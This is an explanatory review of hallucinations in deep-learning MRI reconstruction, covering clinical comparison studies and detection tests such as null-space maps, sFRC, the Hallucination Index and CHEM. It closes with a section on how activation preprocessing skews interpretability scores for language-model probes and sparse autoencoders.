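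The last figure is less alarming than it sounds. An artefact is any feature of an image that does not correspond to anatomy, and many artefacts, such as stripes across the image or ripples beside a sharp edge, look nothing like disease. If the percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5 per cent of the sequences had a new artefact but were rated no worse overall than the standard scan. Either most of the artefacts were minor, or the raters gave them little weight when judging overall quality.

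Some errors were more serious. Hakim and colleagues published FLAIR images from two patients in which the accelerated version had less noise but showed new abnormalities in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional ones, confirmed that there were no lesions. Such false abnormalities fit the usual definition of a hallucination, whether the network created them or failed to remove errors caused by the faster scan.

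The study therefore shows that the product can produce false abnormalities in ordinary patients, but not how often it does. The 84.8 per cent rate covers all new artefacts, and the two patients are selected examples. Counting new artefacts would also miss real lesions that the reconstruction erased.

The claim that hallucinations are rare is not based on a measured rate either. The survey describes hallucinations as poorly investigated, and it concludes that they are rare mainly because the acceleration factors in use are low and reports are lacking. It also states that nobody has reported hallucinations with commercial tools under recommended protocols, but its case of the vanishing metastases involved a commercial tool. The survey does not give the acceleration factor for that case, so it is unclear whether the hospital followed a recommended protocol.

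The survey team also expects radiologists to recognise most hallucinations, because an invented structure may have an unnatural shape or appear in only one slice or one type of image. This is how Hakim and colleagues ruled out the false abnormalities in the temporal lobes. The method works less well for a lesion that has disappeared, because the radiologist sees nothing to check. It also requires another image in which the network has not made the same mistake.

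Doctors had similar worries that compressed sensing would cause many misdiagnoses, but hospitals adopted it and now use it routinely. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, although errors from compressed sensing are often easier to recognise than a network's.

### Comparisons in which faster scans held up

Some of the best evidence for learned reconstruction comes from a knee MRI study of a research model from the fastMRI project, not a commercial product. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, Recht, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) discarded data from the scans of 108 patients to simulate a roughly 3.5-fold acceleration. Six radiologists then looked for knee damage in both the standard and the accelerated images.

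The researchers used an interchangeability test, which measures whether swapping one type of image for another makes doctors disagree more. Suppose two radiologists read the same standard scans and disagree about a torn meniscus in 10 per cent of patients. If one of them switches to accelerated images and the disagreement rises to 12 per cent, the switch accounts for the extra 2 percentage points. The test can be done without knowing which patients really have a tear. Recht and colleagues found that swapping the images would produce conflicting opinions in no more than 4 per cent of cases for any type of damage. All six radiologists rated the accelerated images higher.

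The same group then tested scans that were actually run faster. For *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023) scanned 170 patients with both the hospital's usual protocol and one that took nearly half the time. Six radiologists again found the two protocols equivalent for detecting tears and damage to bone or cartilage, and the accelerated images had better overall quality.

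This is much stronger evidence than a leaderboard score, because the patients actually had fast scans and the radiologists looked for disease. But it is limited to common knee injuries on scanners at one institution, and an interchangeability test is insensitive to rare errors. If the network erased a tear in one patient in 500, disagreement would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, too little for a study of this size to detect.

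Studies of commercial products have more often tested which image looks better. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025) compared 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, covering the brain, spine, neck and other areas. Each pair consisted of a conventional scan and a faster one reconstructed with Siemens' Deep Resolve. Deep Resolve cut the average time per sequence from 111 to 54 seconds.

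Four readers compared the paired images side by side without being told which was which. They rated their preference on a scale where 3 meant no preference and 5 meant a strong preference for the deep-learning image. The average rating was 3.56 overall, 3.33 for diagnostic quality and 3.06 for artefacts. One reader described some of the choices as "splitting hairs", and agreement between readers was low, at 0.06 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

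Lyo and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign that the images were functionally equivalent. That is plausible for general appearance, since readers who see no real difference will choose inconsistently. The low agreement is weaker evidence that the images were equivalent for diagnosis, because the readers did not count lesions or check their findings against a known answer.

In written comments, the readers noted vertical bands, stronger ripples beside the spinal cord and more visible artefacts from pulsing fluid in the deep-learning images of the spine. They found the boundary between grey and white matter less clear on some brain images, which could matter for patients with epilepsy. However, they could more easily see a small vein that runs through many multiple sclerosis lesions. The researchers saw no clear case of disease being hidden, but they did not count how often the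 artefacts occurred. Some doctors at the hospital prefer to mix accelerated and conventional sequences in the same examination.

Larger studies of other parts of the body have also favoured learned reconstruction. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* (2025) describes a prospective study of 166 patients who each had a conventional scan and a faster scan with learned reconstruction. Three readers found better image quality, fewer artefacts and clearer anatomy in the images from the faster scan, but the contrast-to-noise ratio was no different.

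Deep-learning reconstruction can sharpen edges without making tissue detail clearer. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* (2026) compared images of the eye sockets and the tissue around the eyes. Two raters mostly agreed that the deep-learning images were sharper, but they disagreed about whether detail inside the tissues was better or worse on images taken after an injection of contrast agent. Their confidence in detecting abnormalities did not change with either type of image.

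### Brain metastases and tumour left after surgery

Two studies looked more directly at whether doctors see the right lesions. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, tested two Canon products on 47 patients. One removes noise, and the newer one also increases resolution. The researchers reconstructed each scan with both products, so the two sets of images came from the same measurements.

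Twenty-one of the patients had a total of 117 brain metastases, 68 of them under 5 mm. Two reviewers identified them using earlier and later scans, other types of image and medical records. Three other readers then searched the images without that information.

| Reader | Metastases found, noise removal only | Metastases found, with super-resolution | False positives, noise removal only | False positives, with super-resolution |
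|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 92 | 95 | 72 |
| 2 | 102 | 107 | 166 | 133 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 71 | 39 |

Asari and colleagues combined the readers' findings and their confidence in each one into a score similar to the area under a ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a test distinguishes disease from no disease. The score rose from 0.797 to 0.842 with super-resolution, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The number of metastases found did not change significantly for any reader, and the most experienced reader found three fewer, so much of the improvement may come from fewer false alarms.

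Fewer false alarms are reassuring for a method that might add lesions that aren't there. But both products use neural networks, and the study did not compare them with conventional reconstruction. It shows that one learned method did better than the other on the same data, not how many metastases readers would have found with conventional images.

Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, studied a harder kind of scan, which checks for remaining tumour just after surgery on tumours in the head. Each of the 33 patients had conventional sequences at R = 2 and faster ones at R = 4, reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost. The faster sequences took 42 per cent less time on a 1.5-tesla scanner and 29 per cent less on a 3-tesla one, which has a stronger magnet.

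A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist judged the images independently. They preferred the deep-learning images in 91 per cent of ratings at 1.5 tesla and 97 per cent at 3 tesla. In eight ratings, the doctor saw remaining tumour on the deep-learning images but not on the conventional ones, and the reverse never happened. Five of the eight came from the neurosurgeon, two from the radiation oncologist, one from the neuro-oncologist and none from the neuroradiologist.

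These extra findings could be real tumour that the conventional images had hidden, harmless changes after surgery that looked more suspicious in a sharper image, or false detail. Ruff and colleagues had no independent way to establish which patients still had tumour, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Missing remaining tumour, or reporting tumour that isn't there, could affect treatment.

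Whole-image scores would not have revealed these disagreements. Images taken after an injection of contrast agent show most clearly whether a tumour is still taking up the agent, and the learned and conventional versions of these images had an average SSIM of 0.984.

Ruff and colleagues also describe the product in unusual detail. Deep Resolve Boost is an unrolled network that Siemens trained on more than 25,000 complete slices from scans of volunteers. Brains with a fresh surgical cavity probably looked quite different from most of these slices. Lin and Heckel found that networks trained only on healthy brains handled small abnormalities well, but that result does not establish how a network will handle tissue just after an operation.

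### Separating the network from the faster protocol

Most of these comparisons, like the CT trial of liver metastases, change both the scan and the reconstruction, so either could cause a difference between the images.

A spine scan in the survey shows how easily the two can be confused. An accelerated image of a patient's lower back showed uneven signal inside the spinal canal that resembled a tumour. A standard scan several days later was normal. The physicians suggest that the shorter scan may have altered the signal from the moving fluid around the nerves, or left that signal too little time to recover between pulses. If either is right, the false tumour was already in the measurements before the network received them.

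The surgery study has a similar complication. At 1.5 tesla, the conventional and deep-learning T1 images came from different types of sequence because Deep Resolve Boost did not support the older type. Seven of the eight extra tumour findings came from that scanner, so the change of sequence may have contributed to them.

A cleaner design reconstructs the same measurements twice, with and without the network. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* did this for breast scans of normal length, using Siemens software. The network's images had less noise, and readers found structures easier to see, although the measured contrast hardly changed. This design isolates the network's effect, but it doesn't show how the network performs with fewer measurements, which is the use most hospitals buy it for.

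Scanner settings also affect how many artefacts appear. Velling, Brix and colleagues (2025) scanned a phantom and one volunteer with Deep Resolve Boost while varying three settings, including the number of averages (how many times the scanner repeats a measurement to reduce noise). More averages did not improve the deep-learning images and sometimes made them worse. Measuring an area well beyond the edge of the body removed the artefacts. The exact recommendations are tentative because the study had only one volunteer, but the results suggest that two hospitals using the same product could have quite different error rates. Different settings could also explain part of the disagreement between the survey team and Iagaru and colleagues.

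Software measurements of an image can be biased even when the image contains no false structure. In people with multiple sclerosis, one study in the survey found that brain volume measured 0.9 per cent smaller on accelerated scans and the thalamus 4 per cent larger. The brain shrinks by about 1 per cent a year in a healthy adult and about 3 per cent in a person with Alzheimer's disease. If a hospital switched to accelerated scans between two annual visits, the switch could therefore add the equivalent of almost a year of healthy shrinkage to the measured change. Another study found broadly similar measurements of the brain's cortex with a 60 per cent shorter scan, so the bias may depend on the product and the brain structure being measured.

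### Errors that routine use does not reveal

Small studies can easily miss a rare but serious fault. If a fault affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that a study of n patients includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 26 patients in the study by Lyo and colleagues, this chance is 5 per cent when p is 11 per cent, so finding no hidden disease is compatible with a fault in up to about one patient in nine. For the 170 knee patients, the corresponding limit would be 1.7 per cent. To rule out a fault that affects more than one patient in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no cases.

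The calculation also assumes that the researchers would recognise every fault. To do that, they would need a second scan and someone to search both scans for small lesions. Few of the studies in the survey clearly did this. A study that collects only image ratings could include 3,000 patients and still miss the faults.

Routine use involves many more patients but usually provides no second scan to compare. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes an accelerated examination for suspected stroke that takes 3 minutes 4 seconds, compared with 14 minutes 18 seconds for the conventional one. A hospital that did both would lose the time saved. Hospitals also have little reason to expect a problem. In an article by UCLA Radiology (2025), its director of MRI operations calls Deep Resolve "a win-win" because the faster scans do not lose image quality.

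Software that enhances finished images leaves the original for a radiologist to check, but when the network is built into the scanner, the hospital often cannot see the image without the network's changes. In either case, the hospital no longer has the longer conventional scan. The survey team points out that radiologists may still be legally responsible for judging whether the tool works properly, although nobody has explained how.

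A missing lesion can therefore go unnoticed until the patient has another type of scan or the disease progresses. Even then, a doctor may assume the lesion is new. The vanishing metastases were noticed because the patient had standard scans before and after the accelerated one. A lack of similar reports is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

One hospital study in the survey covered 7,346 examinations on ten scanners, enough to find uncommon errors, and compared two acceleration tools. The tool that worked on finished images shortened the scan by up to 53 per cent and the patient's time in the room by up to 41 per cent. The tool that worked on k-space shortened the scan by up to 27 per cent but barely changed the time in the room. The survey reports no count of missed or invented lesions from these examinations.

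## Tests built to detect invented or missing detail

Finding hallucinations by hand requires a second scan and a radiologist to search both images. Researchers have therefore built automatic tests, but most need a reference image, usually from a complete scan. Developers can run tests that need a reference before releasing a product, but hospitals cannot run them on patients who have had only the fast scan.

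### Which errors count as hallucinations

Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA define a hallucination in a medical device as a plausible error. A hallucination is "impactful" if it makes the device worse at its task and "benign" if it does not. Errors that are obvious, or that users can trace to a known fault of the machine, do not count as hallucinations, however harmful they are. Streaks across a CT image are therefore an ordinary artefact, while the false loops of bowel in their CT example are hallucinations.

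The definition depends on the viewer and the task. An error that fools a patient may be obvious to a radiologist. A false vessel might not matter to a doctor looking for a fracture, but it could matter to a surgeon who uses the same image later. In their paper, which is a research article and not FDA guidance, Granstedt and colleagues leave the question of how plausible an error must be to future studies. They recommend testing how well people or programs perform several medical tasks with the images, because a method can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another. They consider an adversarial search insufficient because it shows that a network is unstable but not whether the resulting error would fool anyone.

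Experts disagree about where the hallucinations in an image are. For *HalluGen* (2025), two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The same study gives examples of hallucinated images that scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than slightly blurred but correct ones. Anyone building a hallucination detector therefore lacks both a reliable score and an agreed set of answers to test it against.

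### Separating what the scanner measured from what the method added

Bhadra and colleagues split a reconstruction into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space, which the method had to supply. They then map the errors in each part, without having to judge whether the image looks plausible.

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. The true image is (15, 5), so the reading is 20, and a network returns (5, 16). The measured part of this output is (10.5, 10.5), which has the same sum as the output, 21, and the null-space part is (−5.5, 5.5). The reading alone gives (10, 10), and subtracting this from the measured part gives the measurement-space map, (0.5, 0.5). The null-space part of the true image is (5, −5), and subtracting this from the output's null-space part gives the null-space map, (−10.5, 10.5). The two maps add up to the total error, (−10,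 11).

A hospital that has a patient's reading can calculate the measurement-space map, but the null-space map requires the true image. The measurement-space map is the less useful of the two, because a data-consistency step would remove the error of 0.5 that it shows and leave the null-space error of 10.5 unchanged.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the null-space map on simulated single-coil brain scans at R = 3. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adults and tested it on 69 of adults and 69 of children. To find structures instead of scattered errors, they smoothed each map, kept the strongest 5 per cent of pixels and dropped regions smaller than 100 pixels. In the remaining regions, the U-Net's median SSIM was 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for children. Total variation scored 0.71 and 0.73, so the U-Net had almost no advantage on the children's scans.

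The researchers also added a phase error to the measurements, which created a false structure in the images from every method. An ordinary error map showed this structure, but the null-space map did not, because the structure came from faulty data. The difference between the maps can help an engineer identify the source of an error, but the false structure could still mislead a doctor.

The validation is fairly limited. SSIM was lower inside the flagged regions than outside them, but this is unsurprising because the null-space error is part of the total error. No radiologist checked the regions. The calculation also requires the forward model and becomes difficult for large imaging systems.

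### Comparing patches with a complete scan

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* describes a test that needs no forward model, only a reference image. Its four authors also work at the FDA, and two of them helped write the definition above. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation, and the test has four steps:

1. Cut the reconstruction and the reference into matching patches, for example of 64 × 64 pixels.
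2. Take the Fourier transform of both patches and group the spatial frequencies into rings, from coarse to fine.
3. Calculate how well the two patches agree in each ring.
4. Find the frequency at which agreement falls below a set level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. If this frequency is too low, flag the patch.

The agreement in a ring is

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate and the sums run over the ring. Coarse shapes nearly always match, and the finest detail is mostly noise, which would not match even between two complete scans. The test therefore looks for disagreement in between.

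The researchers used examples to set the cutoff frequency. For CT, they consulted a medical officer, marked false plaques, dents and distorted shapes in five images, and set the cutoff to catch most patches of this kind. For MRI, they adjusted the settings on one image until the flagged patches overlapped with the null-space map.

The CT networks, SRGAN and the newer SR-WGAN, had to restore images from a quarter of the resolution in each direction. The table shows results for CT images sharper than those used to train SRGAN, and for four MRI images of children.

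| Scan | Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Simple interpolation | 32.86 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| CT | SRGAN | 33.72 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| CT | SR-WGAN | 36.05 | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| MRI | Inverse Fourier transform, complete data | 30.54 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI | Inverse Fourier transform, R = 2 | 29.23 | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| MRI | Inverse Fourier transform, R = 3 | 27.67 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
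| MRI | U-Net, R = 3 | 28.18 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI | Total variation, R = 3 | 28.13 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

Many of the flagged patches contained errors that could matter. SRGAN turned some fat into what looked like air, and radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air where there should be none. The researchers and a medical officer reviewed the flagged MRI patches and found some anomaly in nearly all of them. On smoother CT images like those in its training data, the share of SRGAN's patches that were flagged fell to 3.7 per cent.

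However, sFRC detects local disagreement with the reference, whether or not the error is plausible, so the share of flagged patches is not a hallucination rate. It flagged 39 per cent of patches in interpolated images, although interpolation only blurs an image. It also flagged 31 per cent of patches in MRI images made by a plain inverse Fourier transform at R = 3, which cannot contain null-space hallucinations under Bhadra and colleagues' definition.

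sFRC and PSNR ranked the MRI methods in the same order except for the U-Net and total variation, which differed by only one flagged patch in sFRC. On CT, sFRC ranked SR-WGAN below SRGAN even though SR-WGAN had better PSNR and SSIM, but the researchers acknowledge that false alarms could explain the difference. sFRC is mainly useful for showing a reviewer which parts of an image to check.

Nobody has measured what share of real hallucinations sFRC finds. It missed some altered brain folds that the null-space map also missed. The five CT images used for tuning came from the same patient as the test images. The results also depend on the settings, so two developers could report quite different results for the same network. In a third experiment, with CT scans from 36 angles, sFRC flagged no patches at one cutoff. With a stricter cutoff and smaller patches, it flagged several, and a medical officer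 confirmed errors such as false dark bands and a smoothed bowel wall.

### Scores based on many reconstructions

Some tests use statistics from many images to judge a method as a whole. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, start with a known image, simulate 64 noisy measurements of it and reconstruct each one with a diffusion model. They compare the resulting distribution of images, p, with a second distribution, q, made by adding ordinary noise to the true image without any network. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two:

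H = √(1 − ∫√(pq))

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers calculate it by approximating both as normal distributions. For a single pixel, if both have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are 2 apart, the index is about 0.63.

They tested the index on electron microscope images of neurons. Running more denoising steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the index, so images that were more accurate on average also contained more false structure by this measure. Less noisy measurements lowered both the error and the index.

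Tivnan and colleagues describe a serious limitation of their index. If a method produces noise-free images, the comparison distribution has no noise either, and the index is always 100 per cent. Diffusion models normally run until no noise is left, so in ordinary use the index could not distinguish good models from bad ones. The researchers also suggest using the index as a warning label for radiologists. But calculating it requires the true image, so a label could report only how the method had performed in earlier tests, not how reliable a particular patient's scan is.

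A single score for the whole image can also miss a small error. The sFRC researchers calculated Hellinger distances, where lower is better, for their four MRI images and got 0.230 for the U-Net at R = 3 and 0.264 for the complete data. The U-Net images, in which they had found hallucinations, therefore scored slightly better.

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, look instead for errors larger than a network usually makes. CHEM stands for Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric. It uses conformal prediction, a way of setting error margins from examples with known answers. The researchers convert each output and the matching true image to wavelets, or to the similar shearlets. For every coefficient, they find a margin around the network's value wide enough to contain the true value about 99 per cent of the time. On a new test image, the score for a coefficient is

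min{max(|ŵ − w| − m, 0), θ}

where ŵ is the network's value, w the true value and m the margin. The cap θ, which they set to 1, stops one coefficient from dominating the average. If the network's value is 1.0 and the margin is 0.3, a true value of 0.9 scores 0 and a true value of 0.2 scores 0.5.

Wavelets help because they concentrate a structured error in a few coefficients. If an error has a total size of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, and is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, it is only 0.1 in each pixel and easy to mistake for noise. If four wavelet coefficients can describe the same error, at least one of them must have a magnitude of 5 or more.

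CHEM needs the true image both to set the margins and to calculate the score. A hospital could apply the margins to a new patient's image, but they would show only how large the network's errors usually are, and they are valid only for images similar to the examples used to set them. Because the margins are based on the network's own errors, a network that often makes the same mistake gets wider margins, which may reduce the score for that mistake to zero.

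Li and colleagues tested CHEM on images of galaxies and ordinary photographs, not on medical scans. On the galaxy images, a small network called Learnlets had about the same mean squared error as a U-Net but a much better CHEM score. Late in training, the U-Net's training loss kept falling while its CHEM score got worse.

They also compared the locations that different tests flagged in one galaxy image. Of the pixels in the top 1 per cent of either the CHEM map or the null-space map, only 3 to 5 per cent were in the top 1 per cent of both. That is more than the 0.5 per cent expected by chance, but the two maps mostly flagged different places. Without agreed examples of real hallucinations, there is no way to tell which map is better.

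### Checks on a patient without a reference image

A hospital that has the raw data can simulate a scan of the reconstructed image and compare the result with the real measurements. If the software can produce several reconstructions from one scan, as diffusion models can, a doctor can also check how much they differ. A large difference in either check is a useful warning, but a false detail can pass both.

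The scanner in the earlier example gives a single reading, equal to the first pixel plus one hundredth of the second. The reading now also includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second pixel is 1 if a certain blood vessel is open and 0 if it is blocked. In the training data, 99 per cent of people had an open vessel. One patient's vessel is blocked, so the true image is (1, 0), and the scanner records 1.00.

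A diffusion model returns (1, 1), with the vessel open. This image agrees with the measurements, because it predicts a reading of 1.01, one standard deviation from the real one. The real reading is about 1.6 times as likely with a blocked vessel as with an open one, but open vessels outnumber blocked ones by 99 to 1 in the training data. A perfectly trained model would therefore show an open vessel in 98.4 per cent of its samples. If the doctor asks for 20 samples, there is a 72 per cent chance that all 20 show an open vessel.

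The model in this example is not faulty, since 98.4 per cent of people with a reading of 1.00 do have an open vessel. But the doctor may have ordered the scan to find the other 1.6 per cent. A scan can miss a rare tumour for the same reason. Drawing more samples helps little, because only about 3 in 200 would show the blockage. A better scanner helps much more. If the noise were a fifth as large and the reading the same, only about one sample in 2,700 would show an open vessel.

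Real models can do worse because they may learn the wrong frequencies. Iagaru and colleagues warn that if a model produces images unlike real anatomy, the spread of its samples may also be misleading. They prove that consistent, closely grouped outputs can be wrong even when the model is perfectly trained.

They also produced a case of this kind with one of their networks for handwritten digits. It returned a wrong digit that matched the low-resolution input to within the noise limit. They then repeated the restoration with 50 different noise patterns. In the clearest example, every result differed from the original wrong digit by at most 0.36 and from the true digit by at least 0.85, averaged over the pixels where those two digits differed.

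For a doctor who doubts a particular detail, such as a cyst, Iagaru and colleagues propose a more direct check. It uses the pasting method from their brain-scan experiments. The user pastes normal tissue from another scan over the cyst, keeping only the changes that the scanner would not have registered. There are three possible results:

- The cyst disappears and the image still looks realistic. The scan cannot show whether the cyst is real.
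- The cyst is still there. The measurements support it.
- The image no longer looks like anatomy. The network could not have invented the cyst on top of that particular patch of tissue.

The check also works in reverse, by pasting in a lesion the network may have missed. It would reveal the problem in the blood vessel example, because an image with a blocked vessel fits the reading as well as one with an open vessel.

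This is the most promising of these tests for use on a patient, since it needs no reference image and addresses a specific medical question. But the doctor has to suspect the detail first, and someone has to judge by eye whether the altered image is realistic. The hospital also needs the raw measurements and a linear forward model, which manufacturers may not provide. If both versions of the image fit the measurements, only further measurements can show which is right.

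## Interpretability methods scored on cleaned or preprocessed activations

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output, usually by analysing its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They often remove or rescale some of these numbers before applying a method, then score the method on the altered numbers. This resembles testing MRI reconstruction methods on padded or compressed images, which inflated their scores.

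Recent experiments on language models have measured how much preparing the activations affects interpretability scores. Some of the effects are far larger than those in MRI. Cleaning can raise or lower a score, and sometimes the score on raw activations is the more misleading one.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and their scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

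A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these vectors as input. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. A company might train a probe to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack. Running one takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but a company running the probe has to choose one, so it also needs to know how many harmful prompts the probe catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

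A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here μ is the average activation vector, each d is a learned direction called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. Most strengths are zero, and a common design keeps only the 64 largest. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Dictionary learning in MRI uses a similar idea.

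The main score is the share of variance that the autoencoder recovers:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

The sums include all the tokens in the test. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and the score is negative if the errors are larger than the variation in the activations.

For a second score, researchers put the reconstructions back into the language model and measure how much its loss, or error in predicting the next token, rises. They often divide this rise by the rise from replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 with the reconstructions and 8.0 with zeros. The rise with the reconstructions is 0.2/5.0, or 4 per cent, of the rise with zeros, so the autoencoder recovers 96 per cent of the loss. If zeros raised the loss only to 4.0, the same autoencoder would recover 80 per cent.

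### How researchers prepare activations

Much of the preprocessing deals with a few extremely large activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest value in one layer of LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values they examined for a short sentence were this extreme. These values occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

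When Sun and colleagues set these four values to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they set the values to their averages, accuracy was 68.94 per cent. The model depends on the massive activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. Researchers studying how a model represents meaning therefore have a good reason to leave them out. The experiment also suggests that replacing activations with zeros is a weak baseline for the loss score, since zeroing only four values can severely reduce the model's accuracy.

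*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains part of the role of massive activations. The model normalises the tokens' vectors before comparing them, which makes the vectors of tokens with massive activations nearly identical. This helps the model direct attention to those tokens.

Several public collections of autoencoders leave out some tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar collection for the Qwen models, developers removed extremely large activations from the training data, but Delisle and Tan found no statement of the cutoff. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), a study of a vision model, researchers separated the 2.37 per cent of image patches with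 the highest norms and trained another autoencoder on them.

Other teams keep every token but rescale the activations. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) normalises them to a mean of zero and a variance of one, using statistics from 50,000 samples. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's vector separately.

Software can also change the activations before researchers see them. OSU NLP Group recommends recording activations after a normalisation layer, which suppresses the outliers. In its guide to training autoencoders, Decode Research usually advises against an option that centres some of the language model's weights as it loads. A researcher who overlooked such a setting could analyse altered activations.

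Researchers also select the prompts. A study of how a model recalls facts may keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose the model answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and a method explains 90 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The method scores 90 per cent on the filtered questions and 66 per cent on all of them.

Another common choice is a balanced set of contrast pairs, such as a true and a false version of each statement. This helps isolate one property, but it can hide false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 97 per cent of harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a balanced test, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. These figures are illustrative. The measured effects below concern how activations are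 prepared more than how prompts are selected.

### How one token can dominate a score

Suppose a researcher tests an autoencoder on 100 tokens, and the average activation is close to zero. One outlier token's vector has a squared norm (the sum of its squared entries) of 9,901, and the other 99 have squared norms of 1 each, for a total of 10,000.

If the autoencoder recovers all of the outlier and half of everything else, it scores (9,901 + 49.5)/10,000, or 99.5 per cent. Without the outlier, it scores 50 per cent. If it recovers half of the outlier and 90 per cent of everything else, it scores 50.4 per cent with the outlier and 90 per cent without it. Removing the outlier token lowers the score in the first case and raises it in the second, with no change to the autoencoder.

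Delisle and Tan measured a closely related effect in ten language models. They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of each and found that a single direction held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. This direction, the first principal component, is the one along which the activations vary most. Massive activations make it dominant. If w is its share of the variance, the unexplained part of the total is

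U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and U₂ is the share in all the others. The autoencoders reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U₁ was close to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 0.99888 and U₂ was 0.330, which gives a total of about 0.00037. The autoencoder therefore recovered 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but missed a third of the variance outside one direction.

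Scanner data gave the more reliable test in MRI, but in interpretability research the misleading score came from raw activations. Scoring a method on activations without any preparation can produce a number that leaves out most of the error. This also happened in a vision model, where an autoencoder recovered 98.7 per cent of the variance but missed 34 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

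Dropping the first token of each text is a standard cleaning step, and its effect depends on the model. The table shows the share of variance that Delisle and Tan measured along the dominant direction before and after this step.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

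Dropping the first token nearly eliminates the problem in GPT-2 and Llama, but hardly changes it in the other two models. Even the Llama result depends on a software default that adds a special start token to each text. When Delisle and Tan turned the default off, dropping the first token reduced the share only from 98.2 to 91.3 per cent. Two papers could therefore describe the same cleaning step but report scores that mean quite different things.

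### Different features behind the same reconstruction

Even a perfect reconstruction does not determine the features. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (10, 0). A feature pointing along (1, 0) reproduces it with a strength of 10. Two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) also reproduce it, each with a strength of 6.25, because their second entries cancel. Both descriptions get the same reconstruction score, just as two images that differ only in the scanner's null space produce the same measurements.

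Researchers often judge a feature's importance by deleting it and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. Deleting one of the two features leaves (5, −3.75), which has half the original dominant part and a second entry that is no longer zero. The feature may therefore seem important mainly because, without it, the other feature's second entry is no longer cancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the rise in loss by removing only the part of each important feature outside the dominant direction.

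They then trained the same autoencoder several times from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Repeating the training could therefore produce an almost entirely different list of the most important features.

A penalty on feature strengths can solve this. In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 10 and the pair has 12.5, so training with the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and barely changed the reconstruction error.

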